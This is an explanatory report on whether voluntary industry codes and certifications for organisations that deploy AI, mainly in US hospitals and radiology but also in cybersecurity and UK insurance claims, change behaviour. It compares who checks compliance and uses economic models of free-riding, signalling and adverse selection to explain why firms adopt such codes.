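# Do industry association codes change how AI deployers behave?

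## What is an association code, and what would count as changing behaviour?

An association code is a set of rules of conduct that goes beyond what the law requires. An industry body writes it, alone or with partners, for its members or its whole sector. Chemical companies, foresters and clothing brands have worked under such codes for decades. Industry bodies are now writing them for organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI), but it is unclear whether the codes change how those organisations behave or mostly make them look more responsible.

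Hackensack Meridian Health, a network of 18 hospitals in New Jersey, is adopting AI models that can detect heart disease and buys some of its AI tools from outside companies. In 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, published guidance for such hospitals with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that clinicians founded and that works with both technology companies and hospitals. The guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, covers how a hospital should choose, check and monitor AI tools, but not how companies build them. A voluntary certification followed in June 2026, and in July Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced that it was the first network in the country to earn it. It is much harder to find out whether any doctor or nurse there now works differently because of the guidance.

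### Who writes the rules, and whom they can bind

The hospital network in this story is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, usually a system that someone else built. The other company in the contract is the *vendor*, which builds or sells the system. The deployer decides which staff use the tool, on which patients, and what happens when the tool is wrong, but it often knows little about how the vendor trained and tested it. Association codes for deployers are different from pledges that AI developers make about their own models. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes one such pledge, a voluntary accord that the heads of several AI companies and the chip maker Nvidia signed at the White House in September 2026.

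"Industry body" covers organisations with very different powers over a deployer. A trade association, such as the American Hospital Association, has firms as members and can bind only those firms, by making its code a condition of membership. Trade associations also spend much of their effort on influencing government. For example, AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026) records the association's advice to the US Food and Drug Administration on regulating devices that contain generative AI. A professional body has individuals as members, such as radiologists or actuaries. A radiologists' body can discipline a member who misuses an AI tool, but membership gives it no power over the hospital that bought the tool.

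An accreditor inspects organisations that apply for its seal, and can refuse the seal or withdraw it. How much this matters to an organisation depends on how much it values the seal. The Joint Commission's AI certification is voluntary, so a hospital can operate without it. A multi-stakeholder coalition such as CHAI brings together deployers, vendors and patient groups but has no power over any of them. Its texts gain force when a body with more leverage uses them, as the Joint Commission did when it developed its certification from CHAI's playbooks.

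These categories overlap, and the type of body matters less than what a deployer stands to lose by ignoring it. The American College of Radiology is a professional body, yet in December 2026 it launched an AI accreditation programme for whole radiology facilities, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). In debt collection, a trade association, the Receivables Management Association International, certifies collection agencies, law firms and vendors against requirements stricter than the law (BBB National Programs, *Trade Associations and the Growing Role of Industry Self-Regulation*).

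The penalty for breaking an association code is usually not a legal one. Mohanty, who interviewed more than a dozen experts for a paper on AI self-regulation in India, defines self-regulation partly by voluntary entry and the absence of legal enforcement. Firms that break a code may face expulsion or a damaged reputation, but they can't be taken to court for the breach itself. However, regulators and courts often look to voluntary standards when they judge whether conduct was reasonable, and BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) gives this as a reason to have such standards.

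### From text to effect

Between a published code and a patient who avoids harm lie several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The industry body publishes the code.
2. Deployers adopt it, by signing up, joining or applying for a certificate.
3. They write it into their own policies, contracts and training.
4. Staff follow those policies in daily work.
5. Fewer people come to harm.

Figures about the first two steps are the easiest to collect and the least informative. When the Joint Commission (2025) announced its partnership with CHAI, it spoke of bringing AI guidance to over 80 percent of US healthcare organisations. That figure describes reach, and a code could reach every US hospital without changing how any of them behaves.

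Many organisations appear not to have even a written AI policy. Ipsos polled 355 healthcare professionals in March 2026 for Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells clinical reference software. According to TechTarget's *Survey*, 48% of the clinicians used generative AI at work every day, but only 27% said their organisation had a published policy on it. Some of the other 73% may work for organisations that have a policy but never told them about it.

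An earlier Wolters Kluwer survey, of 518 providers and administrators in December 2025, found signs of this. Wolters Kluwer reported that administrators were about three times as likely as providers to help develop AI policy (30% against 9%). Yet Healthcare Innovation's *How Should Health System IT Leaders Respond to ‘Shadow AI’?* reports that only 17% of administrators were aware of the main policies, against 29% of providers. EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows* reports that 17% of respondents admitted to using AI tools their organisation had not approved. About one in ten had done so for direct patient care. These findings are self-reported and were gathered by a company that sells approved tools. Both surveys came before the hospital certification existed, so they don't test the code, but they do suggest that hospital practice can differ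 widely from written policy.

A good inspection tries to check for that gap. In Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026), Joel Klein, the chief digital officer of Hackensack Meridian Health, describes how the Joint Commission's reviewers did this. They picked one AI tool from the network's inventory and asked for everything connected with it: the vendor contract, the data behind the decision to buy, and the risk assessment. Then they talked to the staff who were supposed to use it. Klein's questions at that stage were the right ones: "Do they follow it slavishly? Do they not even know it exists?" This goes well beyond reading written policies, though the account comes from the hospital that passed. The review also starts from the hospital's own list of tools, so it would miss a chatbot that a doctor uses on a private account.

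Full compliance at the fourth step does not guarantee the fifth. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the certification does not evaluate individual AI products. If a vendor trained a diagnostic tool mostly on younger, healthier patients, a hospital can convene its committee, question the vendor and train its nurses, and the tool may still miss disease in older patients. The guidance does ask hospitals to look for this sort of bias "when possible".

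The organisational sociologists Bromley and Powell (2012) name these breaks in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. A gap between policy and practice occurs when an organisation announces a rule but does not follow it. A gap between means and ends occurs when the organisation follows the rule but the rule does not produce the intended result. An honest hospital can have the second gap without noticing, because everyone there is following the code.

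Deployers can also adopt good practices or get better results without a code. A hospital may have used AI carefully before any code existed, and errors may fall everywhere because a vendor has released a better model. Good results among an association's members are therefore weak evidence that its code works until someone has ruled out other causes.

### Words for judging a code

A *process rule* requires a procedure, such as having a committee review every AI tool before staff use it. An *outcome rule* requires a result, such as a sepsis alarm missing no more than 5% of cases. The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance consists almost entirely of process rules. It recommends that hospitals "have a process" to monitor performance, another to report safety events and a third to find bias. It sets no maximum error rate for any tool.

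There are decent reasons for this. In an interview for Healthcare Dive's *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (2026), William Walders of the Joint Commission said that the team first considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's AI governance body. It dropped the idea after thinking about small clinics, where the chief operating officer may also handle maintenance. A rule loose enough to fit both that clinic and an 18-hospital network will include few requirements about results.

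Outcome rules have a statistical problem too. Suppose a small hospital treats 40 sepsis patients a year and the code allows its alarm to miss 5% of them, which is two. An alarm that really misses 10%, twice the limit, would still pass in about 22% of years by luck alone. The hospital would need far more patients, or pooled data from many hospitals, to tell a good alarm from a bad one. Process rules are easier to check, since an inspector can confirm in an afternoon whether a committee met, but a hospital can comply with a process rule even if its tools work badly.

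Process rules also make it easier to comply on paper. *Symbolic adoption* means taking on a code's outward form, such as a policy or a badge, without changing daily practice. For example, a hospital might post its AI principles online while its doctors keep pasting patient notes into an unapproved chatbot. The hospital may be sincere but lack the staff to carry out its policy. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), which reviews about five years of studies, reports that earlier research often found a gap between companies' AI principles and the daily work of their technical teams. Adoption of internal policies, oversight boards and documentation has since risen steadily. This is real change at the third step, and perhaps the fourth, but we can't tell from the number of oversight boards whether they ever reject a tool.

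A *selection effect* is a difference between members and non-members that existed before the code and that the code did not cause. The first certified hospital network is an example. According to Healthcare Dive's *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (2026), the certification took three weeks, while the network's internal framework for responsible AI had been in use for four years. The network would probably do better than an uncertified hospital, for reasons that have little to do with the certificate. Selection can also make members look worse than non-members, if poor performers join to hide how they perform (adverse selection). Members may also slacken after joining (moral hazard), but that would be a consequence of joining and not a selection effect.

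*Additionality* is the part of an observed improvement that would not have happened without the code. For example, AI errors at certified hospitals might fall by four per thousand patients. If the vendor's model update would have prevented three of those errors anyway, the code's additionality is one per thousand.

The evidence so far suggests that the code changed little at Hackensack Meridian. Three weeks is a short time to make major changes, although preparing for a review can prompt repairs that aren't mentioned in any press release. The first applicant is a poor basis for generalising, because early joiners tend to be the organisations with the least left to change. CHAI's chief executive says that many of its member health systems are preparing to apply. If a hospital had to build an inventory of its AI tools from nothing to qualify, that would be much stronger evidence that the code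 changes behaviour.

### Two views of what codes are for

People who favour association codes point out that AI tools change faster than legislatures can write rules for them. In US healthcare, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) observe in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it is unclear who should set the rules, validate the models and pay when something goes wrong. A code gives a rural hospital with no AI specialist a list of sensible questions to put to a vendor, years before a statute might. It can also change what is expected of hospitals. Once most of them keep a register of their AI tools, a hospital without one may have to explain why to its insurer or a judge. Mohanty adds that voluntary schemes give policymakers evidence about risks and free regulators to concentrate on the most dangerous uses. BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes and so has a stake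 in the answer, makes much the same case, but does not defend every voluntary arrangement. It says accountability usually takes standards, transparency and independent evaluation, and that a friendly exchange of information is not enough.

Critics focus on what the deployer gains from a code. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) grants that ethical principles for AI are laudable but objects that they are non-binding and often too abstract to guide anyone. It cites Wagner's warning about "ethics washing", in which companies use talk of ethics as a soft substitute for regulation. On this view, a code lets a company gain legitimacy with little effort. In its announcement, Hackensack Meridian called its certificate an honour that recognises it as "a national leader", and said that the certificate "signals" that safeguards are in place. A patient who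 reads this learns that a respected body approved the hospital's governance, but not how often the hospital's AI is wrong, and may not notice the difference.

A code can spread good habits and also hold off a law. Critics and some supporters agree that codes keep regulation away, but these supporters count it as a benefit. Mohanty lists preventing "unnecessary regulatory overreach" as an advantage of self-regulation. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend voluntary reporting of AI safety events partly because it lowers the risk of "stifling regulatory burden".

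Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the code. A code that prevents a handful of errors is a gain if lawmakers were never going to act, but a loss if it took the place of a statute that would have prevented many more. Additionality matters as much here as it does on the ward, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on a guess about what lawmakers would have done.

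## Which association codes now apply to firms that use AI?

Between January 2024 and December 2026, accreditors and industry groups launched at least six codes or schemes for organisations that use AI. Four are for US healthcare, one for security firms and one for the UK insurance industry. Most set out similar procedures, but they differ in whether anyone checks that organisations follow them.

### The guidance for US hospitals

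The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published their guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, in September 2025. It covers diagnostic tools as well as software that schedules appointments, assigns billing codes or handles requests for an insurer's approval of treatment. To prepare the guidance, the Joint Commission held a meeting of groups from across the healthcare industry a year before publication. It also surveyed the hospitals it accredits and reviewed existing frameworks, including one from NIST, the US standards agency.

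The guidance has seven elements:

1. AI policies and governance. The hospital writes AI policies and makes a formal group responsible for choosing and overseeing tools. Someone with technical expertise leads the work, and the hospital's board gets regular updates.
2. Patient privacy and transparency. The hospital protects patient data and tells patients, "when appropriate", that AI directly affects their care.
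3. Data security. The hospital encrypts patient data, limits who can see it and plans for breaches. Its contracts restrict what vendors may do with the data.
4. Quality monitoring. Before buying a tool, the hospital asks how the vendor tested it. Afterwards the hospital keeps checking how well the tool works, more often if the tool informs clinical decisions.
5. Voluntary, blinded reporting. The hospital reports AI safety events to an independent organisation, which shares the lessons without naming the hospital.
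6. Risk and bias assessment. The hospital finds out whether the vendor trained the tool on suitable data and whether anyone tested it on patients like its own.
7. Education and training. Staff learn how to use their tools, what the tools' limits are and where to find the hospital's AI policies.

For example, suppose a hospital buys a tool that predicts which patients will deteriorate overnight. The vendor later updates the model, and false alarms double. If the hospital follows the guidance, it and the vendor have already agreed on who monitors the tool, and the vendor has told the hospital about the update. Someone runs an extra check, notices the false alarms, and tells the vendor and the hospital's leaders. If the alarms put a patient at risk, the hospital also files a blinded report so that other hospitals can learn from it. The hospital itself decides how many false alarms are too many.

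The hospital also decides whether to follow any of these recommendations. Almost all of them use "should", and a few use only "should consider". "Must" appears mainly in passages on privacy, where the law already binds hospitals. One exception is that hospitals "must establish processes" to document the risks and biases of their tools, but the guidance includes no check on whether they do. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, describe the document as non-binding but still suggest that healthcare organisations track it as part of an evolving industry consensus.

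The only penalties in the guidance are for vendors. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest that a hospital reserve the right to audit companies that handle its data, and to penalise those that break the agreement. A large hospital network may be able to negotiate such a clause, but a small rural hospital buying from a big software company may have to accept the standard contract.

The guidance would also give outsiders little information about any particular hospital. A hospital can use its vendor's monitoring tools, so the company that sold the AI may also supply the evidence that it works. Hospitals are likely to report mistakes more openly in blinded reports, because nobody can trace the mistakes back to them. But patients and insurers can't use blinded reports to compare hospitals, and a hospital with many AI errors faces no bad publicity from reporting them.

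### The playbooks and the certification

CHAI followed the guidance with more detailed playbooks, and days later, in June 2026, the Joint Commission launched its certification. More than 100 healthcare organisations, from academic medical centres to community health centres, helped develop the playbooks, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

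The playbooks cover eight topics: AI policy, organisational structure, resources, management of AI over its life cycle, risk and impact assessment, data management, third parties, and training and feedback. Resources and third parties now have their own playbooks, whereas the guidance covered vendors in passages spread across several elements. CHAI describes the contents as baseline controls but expects each hospital to interpret them for its circumstances, so two hospitals using the same playbook could adopt quite different rules.

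The certification standards, which build on the playbooks, have five areas, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*:

- governance
- data management
- reduction of risk and bias
- monitoring and validation of safety and performance
- transparency, education and training

Voluntary reporting of safety events no longer has its own heading, although reviewers may cover it under monitoring. Any healthcare organisation may apply, even without Joint Commission accreditation. 24x7 Magazine describes the target more narrowly, as US hospitals, health systems and "critical access hospitals", which are mostly small and rural.

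The certification does not cover individual AI products or, as Hooper Lundy points out, "appropriate use cases". A reviewer could therefore find a hospital's process for approving AI tools sound without judging whether the hospital was right to approve a particular tool for a particular group of patients.

How deeply a reviewer can look depends partly on time. The Joint Commission's *Responsible Use of Health Data Certification Review Process Guide* (2025), which covers a sister certification, sets out a standard agenda for one reviewer working for one day by video call. The organisation gets 30 days' notice of its initial review and seven business days' notice of a renewal. The reviewer reads the policies, discusses them with staff and managers, reviews improvement plans and examines at least three personnel files. In a hospital group, the reviewer may look at only a sample of the hospitals.

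The AI review may be longer or stricter. At Hackensack Meridian Health, reviewers followed one tool from its contract to the staff meant to use it, which is a better test than reading policies. But if the AI review also lasts a single day and is announced in advance, the reviewer will find it much easier to confirm that a hospital has a procedure than to confirm that night-shift nurses follow it.

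The Joint Commission's certification for the care of particular diseases lasts two years, according to its *Certification Fact Sheet*. After one year, the certified organisation joins a conference call and attests that it still complies. If the AI certificate works the same way, a hospital could replace most of its AI tools before a reviewer came back.

A hospital that fails the AI review loses only the certificate. The Joint Commission has much more power over hospitals through its main accreditation, which is separate from the AI certificate. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, accepts that accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets the programme's conditions.

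Healthcare organisations can also get an AI seal from URAC, another health accreditor. It gave its first AI accreditations in August 2026 to three companies, Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). Competition between accreditors could improve inspections, or it could let applicants choose the easiest accreditor. It is too early to tell which.

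### From self-reporting to inspection in radiology

The American College of Radiology has moved towards stricter checks in steps. In June 2024 it launched ARCH-AI, the "ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI" programme (American College of Radiology, 2024). Radiology providers in the programme work towards a list of good practices and attest that they comply. A provider may attest in good faith and still be wrong about whether it complies.

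The American College of Radiology then published a practice parameter, a type of professional guideline, developed with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. It applies to people who deploy AI or use its results in medical imaging, including doctors, IT teams and administrators. According to the College's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*, the guideline explains how to choose tools, evaluate them before use and monitor their performance. The accreditation programme of December 2026 builds on this guideline.

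To accredit a facility, the College itself will evaluate how the facility selects, deploys, monitors and governs its imaging AI. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) lists the main areas as governance, security and privacy, technical integration, local acceptance testing, staff training and continuous monitoring. Facilities will also keep an inventory of their AI tools. The programme will cover some AI applications that the Food and Drug Administration does not regulate as medical devices, and the accreditor may be one of the few outside bodies to review them.

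Local acceptance testing means a facility tests a tool in its own setting before relying on it. A tool that finds lung nodules accurately on one manufacturer's scanners may miss more of them on another's, and a facility can discover this only by testing the tool on its own scans. Of the requirements in these healthcare schemes, this one comes closest to measuring results, but it is not an outcome rule because the College does not set a minimum score.

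The College describes the programme as independent, and it is independent of each facility that applies. But the College's members are mostly radiologists, who work in such facilities and sometimes own them. The pilot has not started, so nobody yet knows how strict the College will be or how often it will refuse accreditation.

### Security firms and insurers

A security company that a bank hires to test its defences may feed details of the bank's network into an AI tool, and the bank may never find out. CREST, an international industry body for cybersecurity companies, has written nine principles for using AI in such work. Under the version updated in May 2026, firms should tell clients about AI use that may affect them, and whether their data may be used to train a model or sent abroad. Competent staff should review the AI's output and be able to intervene. Firms should also keep records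 of their AI use, assess their AI suppliers and, where practical, have a fallback in case a system fails.

These are process rules, and several are more concrete than their hospital equivalents. A client could ask to see the records or the fallback plan. However, a firm that signs CREST's AI Charter promises only to endorse the principles, which is weaker than promising to follow them. CREST says signatories agree to "publicly support" the principles by recognising them as a practical foundation and helping to shape trustworthy services. Its description of the charter mentions no inspections or penalties. CREST also lets organisations outside the security industry sign if they have a "demonstrable interest" in responsible AI.

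Press coverage can make such a charter sound stricter than it is. Poireault (2026), in *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms*, writes that signatory firms "must" define the scope of their AI activities and that the charter "mandates" human oversight. A client who read only the article might think signatories had accepted binding rules.

CREST announced the charter in a post on 12 June 2026, with about 60 founding signatories (Simpson, 2026, *60+ cybersecurity organisations become founding signatories of the CREST AI Charter*). Poireault dates the launch to 9 July and counts 73 signatories, about 10% of CREST's members. The other members had not signed by then, even though signing commits them to very little. They may disagree with the principles, or they may not have got round to signing.

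CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, told Poireault that it was "absolutely critical" to move quickly to standards that outsiders can assess. The principle on record-keeping would help by giving assessors records to examine. CREST also hopes that its approach will make regulation "less necessary", but clients would be worse off if that happened before those standards exist.

The UK code for insurance claims is older. Verisk's *A groundbreaking code of conduct for insurance claims handling using AI* (2024) describes a collaboration between 127 experts, led by Eddie Longworth, the director of a consulting firm. The code covers organisations and individuals who plan, design or use AI to manage and settle claims, so vendors and deployers can sign the same code. This is unusual among the schemes here, and it is sensible because an unfair decision may come from the vendor's model or from how the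 insurer uses it.

Signatories commit to a fair, equitable and accountable environment for customers, but this is hard for outsiders to verify. If an AI tool values a customer's water damage at £900 when an experienced assessor would have put it at £1,200, the customer sees only the offer and cannot easily tell whether the insurer has broken the code. An auditor could check by having assessors re-value a random sample of claims, but it is unclear whether anyone does this for signatories.

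### Article 95 of the EU AI Act

Article 95 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission's AI Office and the member states to encourage voluntary codes of conduct, but the Act gives these codes little force. Under some of them, companies would apply the Act's requirements for high-risk AI to systems that are not high-risk. For instance, the maker of a shop's customer chatbot could volunteer to meet the Act's standards for accuracy and record-keeping.

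Article 95 also provides for codes that can apply to any AI system, and it explicitly allows deployers to adopt them. Suggested subjects include staff's understanding of AI, energy use, accessibility for disabled people and the protection of vulnerable groups. Individual deployers and associations can both write such codes. These codes are separate from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is for companies that develop large models.

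Codes with these extra commitments are supposed to be based on "clear objectives and key performance indicators". For example, a bank might aim for its chatbot to serve blind customers as well as it serves others. The indicator could be the share of screen-reader users who complete a request, compared with the share of other customers who do. This would be an outcome rule if the code also set a target, and outsiders would learn more from it than from a statement that the bank has an accessibility committee.

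But Article 95 doesn't specify which indicators to use. An association could pick the percentage of staff who have finished an AI course, which is easy to count but reveals little about how customers fare. Article 95 also does not require anyone to approve a code, check compliance or punish a breach. EU data protection law is stricter about voluntary codes: an association submits its code to a data protection authority for approval, and an accredited body monitors the companies that sign and can suspend or exclude them.

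Deployers are probably not using any Article 95 code yet. One candidate is AI & Partners' *Code of Conduct* (2024), which a single Dutch company wrote for deployers. It dates from August, the month the Act came into force. It is on a European Commission website that hosts outside contributions, so being there does not imply official approval. It is unclear whether any deployer has adopted it. The Act as adopted requires the Commission to evaluate the impact and effectiveness of voluntary codes by August 2028, which will be difficult if there are few of them.

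### Which codes have outside checks or penalties?

The table compares the six codes and schemes for deployers. It leaves out URAC's accreditation and the AI & Partners text.

| Code | Author | Who is covered | Type of rule | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital AI guidance (September 2025) | Joint Commission and CHAI | US healthcare organisations | Process | Nobody | Nothing |
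| Hospital AI certification (June 2026) | Joint Commission, drawing on CHAI's playbooks | Healthcare organisations that apply | Process | Joint Commission reviewers | Refusal or loss of the certificate |
| ARCH-AI (June 2024) | American College of Radiology | Radiology facilities that take part | Process | The facility attests to its own compliance | Unclear |
| Radiology AI accreditation (December 2026) | American College of Radiology | Radiology facilities that apply | Process, including local testing | The College, with pilots from early 2027 | Refusal of accreditation; other penalties unclear |
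| CREST AI Charter (mid-2026) | CREST | Security firms and other organisations that sign | Process | No check mentioned | No penalty mentioned |
| AI in insurance claims (January 2024) | A group of 127 experts | Insurers, suppliers and individuals who sign | Broad principles | Unclear | Unclear |

Of the six, only the hospital certification and the radiology accreditation clearly involve a check by someone other than the deployer. The radiology scheme had not started by early December 2026, so of the two, only the hospital certification had sent reviewers to inspect a deployer. The clearest penalty in the table is going without a voluntary seal. A hospital without the seal may lose some prestige, but this does not stop it from using AI tools.

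The two schemes with outside checks also apply only to organisations that ask to be inspected. A hospital that keeps no inventory of its AI tools and doesn't monitor them can avoid failing the review by never applying. Most well-run hospitals haven't had time to earn a certificate, so patients can't yet identify a badly run one by its lack of a certificate.

The six codes in the table are a small sample, weighted towards US healthcare, and stricter codes exist. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, a professional body that also regulates surveying firms, made its standard on the responsible use of AI compulsory for members and regulated firms in March 2026, and it can discipline those who break its standards. Codes in advertising, recruitment, telecoms and banking could also change the count, so the table is better evidence that unchecked codes are common than of what share of all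 codes they make up.

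## Why would competing firms bind themselves, and why might they only appear to?

Following a code costs a firm money that its rivals may not be spending. Firms write codes anyway, partly because customers, regulators and journalists often can't tell one firm in an industry from another, so one firm's mistakes also hurt its rivals. But if outsiders can't tell firms apart, a firm can also sign a code and change very little without being noticed.

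### One firm's failure can cost them all

Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) models how a group's reputation depends on its members' conduct. Outsiders see only part of a member's record, so they judge the member partly by the group's record. They would not need the group's reputation if they could see everything a member had done, but members would have no reason to protect it if outsiders could see nothing.

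In this model a bad reputation can outlast the people who earned it. The working-paper version by Tirole (1993) takes corruption as its main example. Some people are always honest, some always cheat, and opportunists cheat when it pays. If the rewards for bribery jump for one year, the opportunists take bribes. Their records are now stained, so they have less to gain from honesty and keep taking bribes. Outsiders become suspicious of everyone, including newcomers with clean records, because they can't tell who is new. Honesty then earns newcomers too little trust to be worthwhile, so the opportunists among them take bribes too. The corruption continues long after the rewards have returned to normal. In Tirole's example a short crackdown doesn't end it, but he doesn't present this as a general result.

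Tirole's groups consist of people, but in a 2002 book chapter King, Lenox and Barnett applied similar logic to firms in an industry, which they said share a "reputation commons". A commons is a resource, such as a fishery, that many people use and any of them can damage. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) develops the idea and tests it on accidents at chemical plants. It also gives examples from other industries. After a drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of shares in 50 rival companies fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that made them.

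Share prices alone don't prove that reputation is the cause. A recall might reveal a fault in a part that every carmaker buys, and investors would then be right to mark all of them down. Barnett and King acknowledge that these studies did not isolate the mechanism.

Firms can also share penalties, even when nobody thinks they are equally bad. The US government could not work out which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up. Campaigners against poor working conditions boycotted Starbucks and Nike, whose suppliers were no worse than their rivals' and sometimes better. A careful firm in such an industry has good reason to care how its rivals behave, and a code gives it some influence over them. It is less clear whether organisations that use AI are in this position.

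### Why each firm would rather leave it to the others

Suppose an association has fifty members, and following its code costs each of them $100 a year. Each firm that complies improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $1,000, shared equally among all fifty. A firm that complies therefore spends $100 and gets back only $20.

The table shows one firm's yearly gain or loss, depending on what the other 49 do.

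| | This firm complies | This firm shirks |
|---|---|---|
| The other 49 comply | 900 | 980 |
| The other 49 shirk | −80 | 0 |

The firm is 80 better off if it shirks, whatever the others do. If all fifty firms reason this way, each ends up with nothing instead of the 900 it could have had. This is called free-riding, when a firm enjoys a benefit that others pay for.

A penalty can fix this if it costs a shirker at least 80 on average. If the association catches one shirker in ten, the penalty must be at least 800, eight times the cost of complying. If it catches half of them, 160 is enough. If it never checks, no penalty is large enough. Most of the AI codes in the previous section have no clear outside check. The penalty also has a limit, because a member can resign if staying costs more than membership is worth.

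Some firms would comply even if nobody else did. In this example, a firm that receives more than 10% of the benefit gets back more than the 100 it spends, and a household name with 15% would get back 150. The economist Mancur Olson made this point about collective action in general in 1965, and it helps explain how codes get started. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) gives the chemical company Du Pont as an example of a firm with so much at stake in its industry's reputation that it gains by joining, even if others free-ride.

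Large firms that carry the cost may also set the agenda. Barnett's annotated list of papers, *my publications*, summarises a 2013 study which found that trade associations tended to spend more when their largest members' profits fell, but not necessarily when profits fell across the industry.

The example also assumes that benefits add up, so that one shirker among fifty does little harm. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, which draws on a case study of European chlorine companies, argues that an industry's reputation increasingly depends on its weakest member. Suppose a single shirker wipes out the whole benefit. A firm that expects the other 49 to comply would then lose 900 by shirking. But if it expects even one of them to shirk, complying would waste its 100. In that case members need confidence in one another more than they need fines, and a code could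 help by showing each member what the others are doing.

### When a badge is worth believing

A code can protect a reputation that every firm shares, but a careful firm may prefer to stand out from the others. A badge can help it do so if careless firms find the badge too expensive to get. Economists call this signalling, following Michael Spence's 1973 work.

Suppose hospitals can earn a badge by keeping a register of their AI tools and testing each tool on local patients. The badge is worth 60 to any hospital that holds it, perhaps through cheaper insurance. A careful hospital already does most of the required work, so it would spend only 40 to qualify and gain 20 overall. A careless hospital would have to start from nothing and spend 90, losing 30, so it doesn't apply. An insurer that sees the badge can then correctly conclude that the hospital is careful.

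Now suppose the badge requires only a signed form, which costs every hospital 5. All of them take it, because each expects to gain 55. The insurer can no longer use the badge to tell hospitals apart, so it has no reason to keep paying for it. Hospitals might still keep the badge, because not having one would look odd.

Outside checks often distinguish these two badges. The text of the code could be identical in both cases, but a careless hospital that nobody visits can claim to have a register and save the 90. Barnett and King list a credible way of certifying compliance, usually a third-party auditor, among the conditions for a useful signal. Outsiders must also be able to reward or punish individual firms, as an insurer can by changing its prices but a patient in an ambulance can't.

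A perfectly informative badge may not change anyone's behaviour. In the first example, the careful hospital was already careful, and the careless hospital carries on as before. If the badge became worth 100, the careless hospital would gain 10 by spending the 90 to do the work. Every hospital would then have the badge, so it would no longer separate good from bad, but more patients would be safer. An association that wants to change behaviour therefore has to attract firms that still need to improve and make sure they do.

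Firms that perform poorly are the riskiest to admit, because some will join only to hide their poor performance (adverse selection). King and Lenox explain that such firms may be especially keen to join because membership works as a kind of insurance. After an accident, a member can point out that it was following accepted practice. Suppose joining costs 5 a year and saves a firm 500 in legal and publicity costs whenever it has an accident. A firm with a 1% chance of an accident each year saves 5 a year on average, which only just covers the cost of joining, while a firm with a 10% chance saves 50.

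A shared code can leave outsiders knowing less than before. Without one, firms respond to public pressure in their own ways, and an observer can learn something from the differences. King and Lenox describe a common code as a potential "smoke screen" that makes firms look alike. A code can hide the differences between firms only as long as outsiders can't measure performance themselves.

Moral hazard begins when a firm has joined a code and nobody checks whether it complies. An insurer that audited its claims software every month for fear of bad press might cut back to twice a year once it has a membership badge to show reporters. This is worse than ordinary free-riding because the firm now does less than it did before it joined.

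### How a code could work without formal penalties

Many sociologists and political scientists think this account is too pessimistic. Olson's reasoning suggests that large groups can't protect a shared resource without some form of compulsion, yet some do. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that managed fisheries, forests and groundwater without a government or a private owner in charge. Hotel owners at Niagara Falls also agreed to limit development that would have spoiled the view, according to a 1996 study by Ingram and Inman cited by Barnett and King. But the members of Ostrom's communities could watch each other and enforce their rules, which is harder for fifty companies in different cities.

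Peer shaming is the closest substitute for a fine. Executives in an industry meet for years and care what their peers think. If an association shows a ranking at a closed meeting of chief executives, the head of the lowest-ranked firm will be embarrassed in front of people who understand what the ranking means. Rivals are also harder to fool than most regulators because they know the business better. In the fifty-firm example, the penalty had to be 800 because the association caught only one shirker in ten. If it accurately ranked every member every year, embarrassment equivalent to a penalty of 80 would be enough.

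A code could create norms that work even when nobody checks compliance, by changing what managers think their job includes. King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's environmental and safety code, whose text extended a company's responsibilities beyond its factories to the whole life of its products. Similarly, a hospital manager might come to see running an unmonitored AI tool as bad practice, like leaving a drug cupboard unlocked, and would then monitor the tool without any threat of a penalty.

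Shared knowledge helps firms that want to comply but don't know how. The code gives them instructions, and members can swap advice when they meet to discuss it. If a template from another member cuts a firm's compliance cost from 100 to 15, and the firm gets back 20 through the industry's reputation, complying becomes profitable. One improvement can also lead to another. For example, as a factory reduces its waste, the remaining waste becomes easier to see and understand.

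All of these should help the worst performers most, because they face the most pressure and have the most to learn. But King and Lenox also cite a study of 16 chemical facilities in which information flowed more easily among the more advanced firms, perhaps because a firm needs some expertise before it can use advice.

The case for know-how is especially strong for small organisations. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, point out that some firms break a code's rules because they lack the capacity to follow them, and that the right remedy depends on the cause. A fine won't teach a rural hospital how to test an algorithm and might persuade it to leave the scheme, whereas a day of someone's help could solve the problem.

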